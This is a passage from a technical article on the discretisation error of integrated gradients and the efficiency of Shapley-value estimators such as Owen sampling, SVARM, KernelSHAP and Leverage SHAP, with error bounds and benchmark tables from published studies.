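$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t_k(x - x')\bigr).$$

With $m = 1$, the right Riemann rule uses only the gradient at $x$. For the importing firm, whose spending rose by 86, this gave attributions that added up to 130.5. Using only the gradient at the midpoint of the line instead gives 8.1 for the amount, 61.9 for the price and 14.6 for the exchange rate, a total of 84.6. These attributions are much closer to the exact values of 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1.

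When the baseline and points are fixed, all of the error is discretisation error, so averaging repeated runs does not reduce it. Results vary between runs only if the user draws baselines or points at random, or leaves a random component of the model switched on.

Rounding can still cause differences between machines. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) reports this problem for Guided IG, a variant whose path depends on the gradients computed along it. Its attribution maps looked starkly different on a GPU and a CPU. Rounding cannot change a straight-line path in this way, because the points on it don't depend on earlier gradients.

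### Error on smooth models

Let $g_i(t)$ be the integrand for feature $i$, including the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Suppose it is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that $|g_i(s) - g_i(t)| \le L|s - t|$ for any two points. On the part of the line from $(j-1)/m$ to $j/m$, the right rule replaces $g_i(t)$ by $g_i(j/m)$, which is wrong by at most $L(j/m - t)$. Integrating this over one part gives $L/(2m^2)$, and adding up the $m$ parts gives

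$$\bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i - \mathrm{IG}_i\bigr| \le \frac{L}{2m}.$$

If $g_i(t) = Lt$, the error is exactly $L/(2m)$, so the bound cannot be made smaller without further assumptions.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) gives a version of this bound for the sum of all attributions. If the gradient of $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$ along the line, the error in the sum is at most $K\|x - x'\|^2/(2m)$. For the same $K$, a baseline twice as far from the input can therefore require four times as many steps for the same accuracy.

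Midpoint and trapezoid sums converge faster when $g_i$ has a bounded second derivative. Around the centre $c$ of one part, a Taylor expansion gives

$$g_i(t) = g_i(c) + g_i'(c)(t - c) + \tfrac12 g_i''(\xi)(t - c)^2$$

for some $\xi$ in that part. The linear term integrates to zero. Integrating the last term and adding up the parts bounds the error of the midpoint rule by $\max|g_i''|/(24m^2)$. The corresponding bound for the trapezoid rule is $\max|g_i''|/(12m^2)$.

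For the ten-feature product, where $g_i(t) = t^9$ and every attribution is 0.1, the difference is large at $m = 50$.

| Rule | Estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Right Riemann | 0.1103 | +10.3% |
| Left Riemann | 0.0903 | −9.7% |
| Trapezoid | 0.1003 | +0.3% |
| Midpoint | 0.09985 | −0.15% |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.1 | 0 |

The right rule needs 502 steps to bring the error below 1%, compared with 20 for the midpoint rule.

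Gauss–Legendre quadrature is also accurate for non-polynomial integrands that a polynomial can approximate well. Suppose some polynomial $p$ of degree at most $2k-1$ stays within $E$ of $g_i$ over the whole interval. The $k$-point rule integrates $p$ exactly. Its weights are positive and add up to 1, so replacing $g_i$ by $p$ changes the sum and the integral by at most $E$ each, and the total error is at most $2E$. If $g_i$ is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point of the interval, the smallest possible $E$ shrinks geometrically as $k$ grows.

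These rates apply once the points are close enough together to follow the gradient. A steep sigmoid unit may switch on within a hundredth of the line. Its output is smooth, but 50 equally spaced points can miss the transition entirely, and a rule with that few steps behaves as it would for a jump.

### Jumps in the gradient

A ReLU unit switches on when its pre-activation becomes positive, and the model's gradient jumps each time a unit switches on or off along the path from the baseline to the input.

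Take $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. At the point $(t,t)$ on the line between them, the ReLU's input is $2t - 1.5$, which is positive when $t > 0.75$. Both partial derivatives are 0 before $t = 0.75$ and 1 after it, so each feature's exact attribution is 0.25. The right rule with 10 steps has three points above 0.75, at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and gives 0.30. With 50 steps, it has 13 such points and gives 0.26.

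The table gives the estimates from four rules, with the slope of the ReLU at zero set to 0. For Gauss–Legendre, the column heading is the number of points.

| Rule | 10 steps | 12 steps | 50 steps | 52 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Riemann | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
| Midpoint | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Trapezoid | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.218 | 0.259 | 0.261 | 0.244 |

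Which rule is best depends on where the jump lies relative to the nearest points. The error of the right-endpoint rule is the fractional part of $0.75m$, divided by $m$. This is zero at 100 steps and 0.0074 at 101, so adding a step can make the estimate worse.

If the integrand can jump, no rule with points fixed in advance can guarantee an error smaller than order $1/m$. The $m$ points leave at most $m+1$ gaps, whose widths add up to 1, so at least one gap has a width of $1/(m+1)$ or more. The rule has no point inside that gap, so it gives the same estimate for every integrand that jumps from 0 to $J$ there. The true integrals of these integrands can differ by about $J/(m+1)$ or more, so for some position of the jump the estimate is wrong by about $J/(2(m+1))$ or more. The argument holds for any weights, including those of Gauss–Legendre.

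Even when $g_i$ has jumps, the right rule's error is at most $V/m$, where $V$ is the total variation of $g_i$, the combined size of all its rises and falls. The midpoint rule's error is at most $V/(2m)$.

The slope of $g_i$ can also jump while its value stays continuous, for example when a model squares the output of a ReLU. The midpoint and trapezoid rules keep their $1/m^2$ rate here, because only the parts that contain a kink have a larger error than usual, and that error is of order $1/m^2$.

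#### Many small jumps

A large network has thousands of units, and their errors partly cancel. Suppose a jump of height $J$ falls at a random place within one of the $m$ parts. The error of the right rule is then uniformly distributed between 0 and $J/m$, while that of the midpoint rule is uniform between $-J/(2m)$ and $J/(2m)$. With many independent jumps of heights $J_1, J_2, \dots$, the midpoint errors average out to zero and have a standard deviation of

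$$\frac1m \sqrt{\frac{1}{12} \sum_r J_r^2}.$$

With 1,000 jumps of height 0.01, some up and some down, the error of the midpoint and trapezoid sums has a standard deviation of about $0.09/m$ and a worst case of $5/m$. The right rule has the same standard deviation plus a systematic error of half the net change in the gradient, divided by $m$. Midpoint and trapezoid sums are therefore a sensible choice for ReLU networks, although they lose their faster convergence rate.

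#### Exact integration

When every operation in a network is piecewise linear, its gradient is constant between jumps. A program that finds every jump on the line can compute the integral exactly by multiplying each constant gradient by the length of its segment and adding the results. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, describe ExactLine, an algorithm by Sotoudeh and Thakur that does this. They say it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models, and note that it cannot handle attention or layer normalisation.

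For some ReLU networks, a single gradient gives integrated gradients exactly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider networks that have no bias terms, with a baseline of zeros. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the input of every unit by the same number, so no unit switches on or off along the line. The gradient is therefore constant for $t > 0$, and $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is $x_i$ times the partial derivative at $x$. More generally, if $F(tx) = t^k F(x)$ for positive $t$, $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is that product divided by $k$. The ten-feature product has $k = 10$ and a partial derivative of 1 at the input, which gives 0.1 from one gradient.

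Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms. Removing the bias terms lowered top-5 accuracy from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50. In the networks without bias terms, the one-gradient attributions differed from numerical integrated gradients by 1.2% or less on average. In the ordinary networks, the average difference was between 79% and 98%, so one-gradient attributions are not a usable approximation there.

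### How many steps were enough

Theory can't be used to choose a step count for a trained network, because nobody knows the network's Lipschitz constant or the positions of its jumps. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps and, according to Swain and Singhi, advised adding more if the sum of the attributions differs from $F(x) - F(x')$ by more than 5%. Later measurements of how many steps are needed fall both below and above that range, partly because researchers define "enough" differently.

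Hesse and colleagues computed attributions for AlexNet on ImageNet validation images with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps, and compared them with the attributions at 300 steps. They judged 128 steps to be sufficient. However, the 300-step reference has its own discretisation error. If the error with $m$ steps is proportional to $1/m$ and keeps its sign, the difference between the results at 128 and 300 steps is only 57% of the actual error at 128.

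In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divided integrated gradients into the contributions of individual routes through a small ReLU classifier of handwritten digits. From one neuron in the first hidden layer, 16,384 routes lead through the next two layers to the output for the digit 3. They computed the contributions of all these routes for 1,012 images of that digit, using between 8 and 512 steps, and took the 512-step values as the reference.

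At 64 steps, the typical error of a single route was at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution. On the vast majority of images, more than 90% of the strongest routes at 64 steps were also among the strongest at 512 steps. Very small step counts failed in the way expected from the ReLU example. At 8 steps, all 16,384 contributions were exactly zero on 179 of the images, and at 16 steps on 38. The neuron was inactive at every step on these images, so its active stretch of the line must have fallen between the points.

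A larger transformer needed more steps. Liu and colleagues applied the method to ViT-B/16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with the average ImageNet image as the baseline. For 50 images of pill bottles, they compared the sum of the average contributions with the average change in output. The discrepancy was 1.8% of that change at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. At 512 steps, it was 0.05% for mailbags and 0.1% for tape players, but 1.1% for convertibles. Errors of opposite sign cancel in these averages, so the discrepancy for a single image may be larger.

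Niwarthana and colleagues found that fewer steps were enough for a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. They applied integrated gradients to the network's internal representation of the variants because the model accepts only whole-number genotypes. The normalised gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output was 0.052 at 10 steps and 0.011 at 50. Using five times as many steps reduced the gap by a factor of 4.7, close to the factor of 5 that an error of order $1/m$ implies.

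Their own method replaces the straight line with a chain of segments through the genotypes of real patients. Its gap was slightly smaller at the same $m$ (0.041 and 0.008), but it takes $m$ steps on every segment, and a path averages about four segments. The straight line had the smaller gap for a similar number of gradients, with 0.011 for 50 gradients compared with 0.041 for about 41 along the chain.

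#### Image metrics and numerical accuracy

A step count can look sufficient on an image metric while the Riemann sum is still far from the integral. Singhi and Kumari varied the number of steps for InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier, and found only marginal gains beyond about 32. One of their metrics was the insertion score, which measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers as pixels are returned to the image in order of attribution. For the same model and dataset, Swain and Singhi measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output.

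| Steps | Insertion score | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.129 | 37.4% |
| 64 | 0.133 | 16.6% |
| 128 | 0.135 | 6.6% |

From 32 to 128 steps, the insertion score rose by less than 5% while the gap shrank by more than 80%. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, which may stabilize long before their values do. A user who only wants to see the important regions could stop at 32 steps. Reporting the attributions as numbers would take more steps, and even 128 would fail the 5% check on average.

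### Moving the points

Equal spacing wastes steps where the gradient barely changes. Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, places the points closer together where it changes quickly. It starts from the left Riemann rule, which multiplies the integrand at each point by the distance to the next one. For points $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_m$, a first-order Taylor expansion on each part gives the approximate bound

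$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac12 \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2.$$

RiemannOpt minimises the right-hand side. In their experiments on InceptionV3, Swain and Singhi did this in four steps.

1. They chose 200 correctly classified images at random and computed the integrand for every pixel at 128 equally spaced points.
2. They estimated $|g'|$ from the differences between neighbouring points and averaged it over all pixels and images.
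3. They interpolated linearly between these averages and used Powell's method, a search procedure that needs no derivatives, to find the points that minimise the bound.
4. They used those points for every image in the validation set.

The preparation takes about as long as explaining the 200 images, and a user does it once per model. It relies on the gradient changing fastest at similar values of $t$ for all images, and the curves that Swain and Singhi plotted for individual images looked alike. For ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline, the gradient changed fastest at about $t = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the model to recognise.

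A short calculation shows how much the method can gain. The best spacing at $t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{|g'(t)|}$, so a region where the gradient changes four times as fast should have points twice as dense. With many points, the bound falls from $\frac{1}{2m}\int_0^1 |g'|\,dt$ for equal spacing to

$$\frac{1}{2m} \Bigl( \int_0^1 \sqrt{|g'(t)|}\, dt \Bigr)^2.$$

The second expression is never larger than the first, but both are of order $1/m$. For the ten-feature product, $g'(t) = 9t^8$, and the two expressions equal $1/(2m)$ and $0.36/(2m)$. At 50 steps, moving the points reduces the error of the left rule from about 0.01 to about 0.0036. On a smooth model, the choice of rule matters more than the choice of points. Switching to the trapezoid rule with equal spacing reduces the error to 0.0003 and requires only one more gradient.

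Swain and Singhi tested the method on about 40,000 ImageNet images that InceptionV3 classifies correctly. They also applied it to Guided IG and to Blur IG, whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one. The table gives the relative gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output.

| Method | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
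| with RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| with RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| with RiemannOpt | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

The reported reduction in computation from RiemannOpt, up to a factor of four, comes from Blur IG, where 16 steps with RiemannOpt match 64 equally spaced ones. For ordinary integrated gradients, I interpolated between the results and found that 16 points chosen by RiemannOpt match about 29 equally spaced points, and 64 match about 80. At 128 steps there is no gain. One possible reason is that $|g'|$ is estimated on a grid of 128 points, so the estimate cannot show where the gradient changes on a finer scale. The bound also sums the absolute errors over all subintervals, so it ignores any cancellation between them.

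Guided IG hardly benefits. Swain and Singhi suggest this is because its path depends on the sample points, whereas the derivation assumes a fixed path.

The exact integral along a fixed path is the same at any pace, so moving the points changes only the discretisation error, provided that the weights change with them. Niwarthana and colleagues make this point about an attribution method for health records that follows the straight line at an uneven pace. If moving the points still changes the attributions when the number of steps $m$ is very large, the weights are probably wrong.

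### Rules and defaults in Captum and Alibi

Two widely used open-source libraries, Captum for PyTorch models and Alibi for TensorFlow models, offer the same five rules: left and right Riemann, midpoint, trapezoid and Gauss–Legendre. Both default to Gauss–Legendre with 50 steps and a baseline of zeros, according to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* and Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*. Captum also returns the completeness error (the "convergence delta" in its documentation) if the user requests it.

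Two ReLU examples in Captum's tutorial show how a jump in the gradient affects Captum's default rule. The first uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, a zero baseline and the input $(3, 1)$. Captum prints attributions of 1.5000 and −0.5000, which are correct to four decimals. They are this accurate only because the gradient happens to jump at exactly $t = 1/2$. The Gauss–Legendre points are symmetric about the midpoint, so half of the weight falls on each side of the jump.

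The second example uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ with the input $(5, 2)$, which puts the jump at $t = 1/3$. The exact attributions are 10/3 and −4/3, or 3.3333 and −1.3333. With 100 steps, Captum prints 3.3428 and −1.3371, an error of about 0.3%. The same rule with 100 points integrates any polynomial of degree up to 199 exactly.

The tutorial describes Gauss–Legendre as the fastest of the five rules to converge, which is true for smooth integrands but not for ReLU networks. Gauss–Legendre points are denser near the ends of the line, so the gaps in the middle are about 1.57 times as wide as with equal spacing. A jump in the gradient there can cause an error 1.57 times the worst case for the midpoint rule. The default of 50 steps is also lower than the 64, 128 and 512 chosen in the studies of the digit classifier, AlexNet and ViT-B/16. For a deep network,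 it is better to start from the default and increase the number of steps until the attributions stop changing.

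## Accuracy per model evaluation

Fifty gradient steps and fifty random coalitions take very different amounts of computation, so a comparison needs a common unit. For a large model, the natural unit is the forward pass, because running the model takes most of the time. In *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues make the same case for comparing Shapley estimators. They object that most earlier studies counted marginal contributions, which ignores the savings from using one model output for several features.

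### The cost of a step and of a coalition

A gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass. In a fully connected layer, the forward pass multiplies the weight matrix by the vector of incoming values, and the backward pass multiplies the transposed matrix by the vector of derivatives from the layer above. Both products take the same number of multiplications, so the gradient with respect to the input takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Attention layers take about three, because they multiply two computed quantities together and the backward pass needs a separate product for each. The whole network takes about three if the program also computes derivatives with respect to the weights, which attribution does not need. A gradient evaluation therefore takes as much computation as two to three forward passes, regardless of the number of features. It also takes more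 memory than a forward pass alone, because the backward pass reuses intermediate values from the forward pass.

Computing one marginal contribution for each of the $n$ features takes $2n$ forward passes with a separate random coalition for each feature. Using the same coalition for all features, as in Pollmann and Staudacher's version of Owen sampling, reduces this to $n+1$.

Sampling random orders of the features takes slightly fewer model evaluations still. The features join one at a time, so consecutive marginal contributions share an evaluation. Every order starts with the empty coalition and ends with the full one, so each order after the first needs only $n-1$ new evaluations. The variance per draw is the same as for random-q sampling.

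For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, one shared coalition takes 785 forward passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes the equivalent of 100 to 150 passes, less than a fifth as many.

### One evaluation per draw

Some estimators avoid the factor of $n$ altogether by using a single model output to update all the features. Let $z$ be a random coalition written as zeros and ones, with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present, and let each feature enter with probability $q$. The estimate of $e_i(q)$ is

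$$v(z)\,\frac{z_i - q}{q(1-q)}.$$

The fraction equals $1/q$ when $i$ is present (probability $q$) and $-1/(1-q)$ when it is absent (probability $1-q$). The estimate is therefore unbiased, because its expected value is $\mathbb{E}(v(R \cup \{i\})) - \mathbb{E}(v(R)) = e_i(q)$, where $R$ is the coalition of the other features. One forward pass gives the estimate for all $n$ features.

The difficulty is its variance. At a fixed $q$, the mean of the squared estimate is

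$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl(v(R \cup \{i\})^2\bigr)}{q} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl(v(R)^2\bigr)}{1-q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, $R$ is almost always empty and the first term behaves like $v(\{i\})^2/q$. The integral of $1/q$ diverges at 0, so with a uniformly random $q$ the variance is infinite unless $v(\{i\}) = 0$. The second term also makes the variance infinite, because it diverges in the same way at $q = 1$, unless $v(N \setminus \{i\}) = 0$. If a model returns 1 for every input, all marginal contributions are zero and ordinary sampling gives the correct answer from one coalition, but the one-evaluation estimate has infinite variance.

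Averaging the fraction over all values of $q$ that could have produced the coalition makes the variance finite. If the coalition has $s$ members, this average is $(n+1)/s$ for each member and $-(n+1)/(n-s)$ for each feature left out. For the constant model, the estimate then has a variance of $2\,\frac{n+1}{n} H_n$ per draw, where $H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. With ten features this is 6.4, so estimating the attributions, which are all zero, with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 64,000 forward passes.

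Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, give the size-based estimator for an arbitrary sampling distribution and point out that its variance depends on $v(S)^2$, which is usually much larger than a squared marginal contribution. Subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ first removes a constant but does not solve this problem in general.

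#### SVARM

SVARM, an algorithm by Kolpaczki and colleagues, also avoids marginal contributions, but it handles constants better. For each feature, it keeps one running average of the values of coalitions that contain the feature and another of the values of coalitions that lack it. The Shapley value is the difference between the two averages' expected values, provided that sets of the other features have their Shapley weights in both.

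SVARM alternates between two kinds of draw. For the first kind, it picks a size $s$ with probability $1/(sH_n)$, then a random coalition of that size, and updates the first average of every member. For the second kind, it picks $s$ with probability $1/((n-s)H_n)$ and updates the second average of every feature left out. These probabilities produce the Shapley weights, and according to Kolpaczki and colleagues no other pair of distributions does. With $T$ evaluations, of which $2n$ go to initial values for the averages, the variance for feature $i$ is at most

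$$\frac{2H_n}{T - 2n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(v(R \cup \{i\})) + \mathrm{Var}(v(R))\bigr).$$

Adding a constant to the model raises both of SVARM's averages equally and cancels when they are subtracted, but differences between coalitions remain because the two averages come from separate draws. Suppose each of ten features adds 0.1 to the output whatever the others do. Marginal contributions to one shared coalition give all ten Shapley values exactly in 11 evaluations. In SVARM, the value of a coalition still varies with its size, and the bound requires about 9,700 evaluations for a standard error of 0.01. Marginal contributions are therefore better when a coalition's value varies much more than any one feature's effect on it.

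Stratified SVARM removes the variation between sizes by keeping a separate average for each size. Each coalition of size $s$ updates all features at once, its members in one stratum and the rest in another. The algorithm evaluates all coalitions of size 1, $n-1$ and $n$, and draws enough others to put at least one value in each stratum. The minimum number of evaluations grows roughly as $n \log n$ and is about 12,000 for 784 pixels, whereas size-stratified sampling with shared coalitions would need 616,225. However, the algorithm has to store a number of averages proportional to $n^2$.

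In Kolpaczki and colleagues' experiments, Stratified SVARM was clearly more accurate than random orders and KernelSHAP on three kinds of synthetic game. When they explained a sentiment classifier, an image classifier and a model of income, each with 14 features, a version of Stratified SVARM that never draws the same coalition twice was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, and both were more accurate than the other methods. They compared only algorithms without parameters to set, which excludes Owen sampling because it requires choosing $Q$ and $M$.

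### The budget for the ten-feature product

On the ten-feature product, random-q sampling needs 900 coalitions to reach a standard error of 0.01, which is 10% of the true value. The table lists the number of forward passes needed for this and other methods.

| Method | Draws or steps | Forward passes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random q, separate coalitions for each feature | 900 per feature | 18,000 | 0.01 |
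| Random q, shared coalitions | 900 | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| Random orders | 900 | 8,102 | 0.01 |
| SVARM | about 5,300 | about 5,300 | at most 0.01 |
| q-stratified, many parts, shared coalitions | 474 | 5,214 | 0.01 |
| One evaluation per draw, weights by size | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Every coalition once | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Stratified SVARM | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, Gauss–Legendre | 5 gradients | equivalent to 10–15 | 0 |

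With ten features, sampling $q$ is unnecessary, stratified or not. Evaluating all 1,024 coalitions gives every Shapley value exactly, with about a tenth of the model evaluations that random-$q$ sampling uses. Stratified SVARM is exact here because a coalition's value depends only on its size.

The one-evaluation estimator does well only because the product is zero for every coalition except the full one. If the model returned the product plus 1, all Shapley values would stay the same, but the estimator would need about 68,000 evaluations instead of 1,000, unless the user subtracted the baseline output first. The methods based on marginal contributions would need the same number of evaluations as before.

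Integrated gradients needs by far the least computation, but the comparison is fair only because both methods estimate the same values on this model. On a model such as $x_1 x_2^2$, where they estimate different values, integrated gradients does not give the Shapley values however many gradient steps it uses, although they can be computed exactly with four forward passes.

### Equal samples on credit-card data

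Okhrati and Lipani's test on 15 credit-card features shows how much the choice of unit matters. The table lists the errors at 2,000 samples per customer alongside the run times.

| Method | Mean squared error (millionths) | Time per customer (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Owen sampling | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| Halved Owen sampling | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Okhrati and Lipani compared the two methods at equal numbers of samples, not equal numbers of model evaluations. In Owen sampling, a sample is one coalition, which takes 16 evaluations with sharing and 30 without. In the older method, a sample is one random order, and each order after the first takes 14 evaluations if the program reuses every value.

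With sharing, 2,000 coalitions take 32,000 evaluations, enough for about 2,290 random orders. The error of random orders would then fall to about 0.49 millionths, still larger than that of Owen sampling. Without sharing, the coalitions take 60,000 evaluations, enough for almost 4,290 orders and an error of about 0.26 millionths. Random orders would then be more accurate than ordinary Owen sampling, but not more accurate than the halved version.

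Owen sampling ran three times as fast, though Okhrati and Lipani caution that the run times may depend on their hardware. With efficient code, the two methods would need similar numbers of evaluations, so much of the difference probably comes from the implementation, such as the time taken to generate random orders and look up which features precede each one. For a small network, these operations can take as long as running the model.

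The test is informative about variance but doesn't show a practical saving in computation. Fifteen features have only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ coalitions, so an exact calculation would have taken about as many model evaluations as the 32,000 used per customer.

Their second data set consists of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, too many to compute exact Shapley values. As the number of samples rose from 2 to 200, the estimates from halved Owen sampling fluctuated least. Low fluctuation does not rule out grid bias, because an estimate can settle quickly on a wrong value.

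### The benchmark on three tree ensembles

Chen and colleagues compared a wider range of estimators on three XGBoost models, which predict the progression of diabetes from 10 features, death within five years from 79, and the number of comments on a blog post from 280. For each model, they explained one input against one baseline, ran every estimator 100 times, and split the mean squared error from the exact Shapley values into squared bias and variance.

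The reported budgets are in samples, and one sample appears to be one model evaluation, judging by which estimators produced no result at small budgets. For example, with 280 features and 500 samples, Owen sampling has a result but its antithetic version does not. Owen sampling needs 281 evaluations for one coalition shared by all the features, and the antithetic version needs 562 for a pair of coalitions.

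The table gives the variances for the 79-feature model. Chen and colleagues' Owen sampler places its grid by the trapezoid rule.

| Sampler | 500 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Owen sampling on a grid | 0.108 | 0.00129 |
| Random q | 0.335 | 0.00154 |
| Owen sampling on a grid, antithetic pairs | 0.060 | 0.00024 |

At 500 samples, the grid has less than a third of the variance of random $q$, but this overstates its advantage. That many samples allow only six shared coalitions, or three grid values with two coalitions each. At two of those values, 0 and 1, the coalition is fixed, so they add no variance, but using so few grid values biases the estimate. The squared bias was 0.016, or 13% of the grid's total error, compared with 1% for random $q$. The grid's total error was still much lower, at 0.124 against 0.339.

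At 100,000 samples, spreading $q$ evenly reduces the variance by only 16%, compared with a limit of 47% for the ten-feature product. Most of the variance on this model therefore comes from which features are present at a given $q$. Pairing reduces this part and lowers the grid's variance by a further 81%.

On the 10-feature model at 500 samples, the grid's measured squared bias was 1.03 and random q's was 0.14. Over 100 runs, even an unbiased estimator will by chance show a squared bias averaging 1% of its variance. This accounts for about 0.2 of the grid's 1.03 and all of random q's 0.14. At 1,000 samples, the grid's squared bias fell to 0.11, no more than chance would produce. Even at 500 samples, the grid's total error was lower than random q's (24.0 against 29.8), so its lower variance outweighed its bias here too.

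#### Sharing and adaptive sampling

Chen and colleagues also ran random-q sampling one feature at a time, without sharing coalitions. In theory, this raises the variance by a factor of $2n/(n+1)$, which is 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0 for the three models. At 100,000 samples, the measured factors were 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4.

The advantage of giving up sharing is that a program can treat each feature separately, using more evaluations for features whose marginal contributions vary a lot and stopping early on those that have little effect. Chen and colleagues call this adaptive sampling. The table compares it with the main alternatives, again by variance at 100,000 samples. The squared biases were at most about 3% of these variances.

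| Estimator | 10 features | 79 features | 280 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen sampling on a grid | 0.115 | 0.00129 | 129 |
| Owen sampling, antithetic pairs | 0.107 | 0.00024 | 79 |
| Random orders, antithetic pairs | 0.094 | 0.00027 | 79 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.081 | 0.00165 | 1,032 |
| KernelSHAP, antithetic pairs | 0.060 | 0.00021 | 77 |
| Owen sampling by feature, adaptive | 0.188 | 0.00068 | 41 |

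Paired KernelSHAP was the most accurate on the two smaller models, although its lead over paired Owen sampling was small on the 79-feature model. On the 280-feature model, adaptive sampling had about half the variance of any estimator that shares its evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest that when a model has many features, more of them have almost no effect. To test this, they added 100 features with no effect to the diabetes data. All methods converged more slowly, but the adaptive ones slowed the least.

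As with the credit-card data, some of these budgets are larger than an exact calculation requires. The 10-feature model has 1,024 coalitions, so of the budgets tested, sampling saves computation only at 500 and 1,000 samples.

### Regression estimators since 2024

Newer benchmarks focus on regression, following KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP fits an additive model and uses its coefficients as the Shapley estimates, so every evaluation contributes to all of them. The fit constrains the estimates to sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. If the game is additive, the fit is exact once the sampled coalitions determine the coefficients.

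KernelSHAP draws a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, which favours very small and very large coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace this rule with one based on leverage scores, which measure how strongly each data point can influence a regression. They prove that a coalition of size $s$ has leverage score $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so drawing coalitions in proportion to these scores makes all sizes from 1 to $n-1$ equally likely. Random-q sampling has the same distribution, excluding the empty and full coalitions, so their method, Leverage SHAP, differs from it mainly in how it uses the coalition values.

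Leverage SHAP also pairs coalitions with their complements and never evaluates the same coalition twice, as does the optimised version of KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight data sets with $10n$ evaluations each. They measured error as the squared distance from the true Shapley values, divided by the squared length of the true vector. On one data set the budget covered every coalition, and both Leverage SHAP and optimised KernelSHAP were essentially exact. On the other seven, Leverage SHAP had between 29% and 92% less error than optimised KernelSHAP. Pairing reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of roughly four or more, a larger effect than that of the new distribution.

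Musco and Witter's error bound for regression is proportional to how badly the best additive function fits the game, and in their experiments the error of all the regression methods grew with this misfit. Fitting the function also adds running time proportional to the number of evaluations times $n^2$, which matters when the model runs quickly.

Witter and colleagues combine regression with the one-evaluation estimator. Their method first fits a simpler function $f$ to the game and then samples only the remainder, $v - f$:

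1. Draw random coalitions, evaluate each once, and divide them into ten groups.
2. For each group, fit $f$ to the values in the other nine.
3. Compute the Shapley values of $f$ exactly, which is fast if $f$ is linear or an ensemble of trees.
4. Apply the one-evaluation estimator to $v - f$ on the group left out, and add the result to the Shapley values of $f$.
5. Average the ten results.

Because Shapley values add across games, the estimate is unbiased even when $f$ fits poorly, as long as $f$ is fitted on different coalitions from those used to estimate the residuals. Otherwise, a flexible $f$ follows the values it was trained on and leaves misleadingly small residuals. A good fit reduces the noise because it leaves less to estimate by sampling.

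The table gives the relative squared error with $40n$ evaluations, averaged over eight data sets.

| Estimator | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP (random orders) | 0.00148 |
| Optimised KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Regression-adjusted, linear $f$ | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Regression-adjusted, trees | 0.00014 |

The version with trees had one eleventh of the error of random orders, and the lowest error on seven of the eight data sets. Leverage SHAP had lower error on the eighth, a set of property prices. With very small budgets, the trees have too little data to learn from, and Witter and colleagues report that KernelSHAP is more accurate.

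Their results for larger problems may overstate the method's accuracy. They need exact Shapley values to measure the error, so for 30 or more features they explained a random forest, which other trees can approximate unusually well. For smaller problems, they explained neural networks. Fitting ten tree ensembles also takes time. A faster version fits one function to all the coalitions, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large for trees and it is no longer unbiased.

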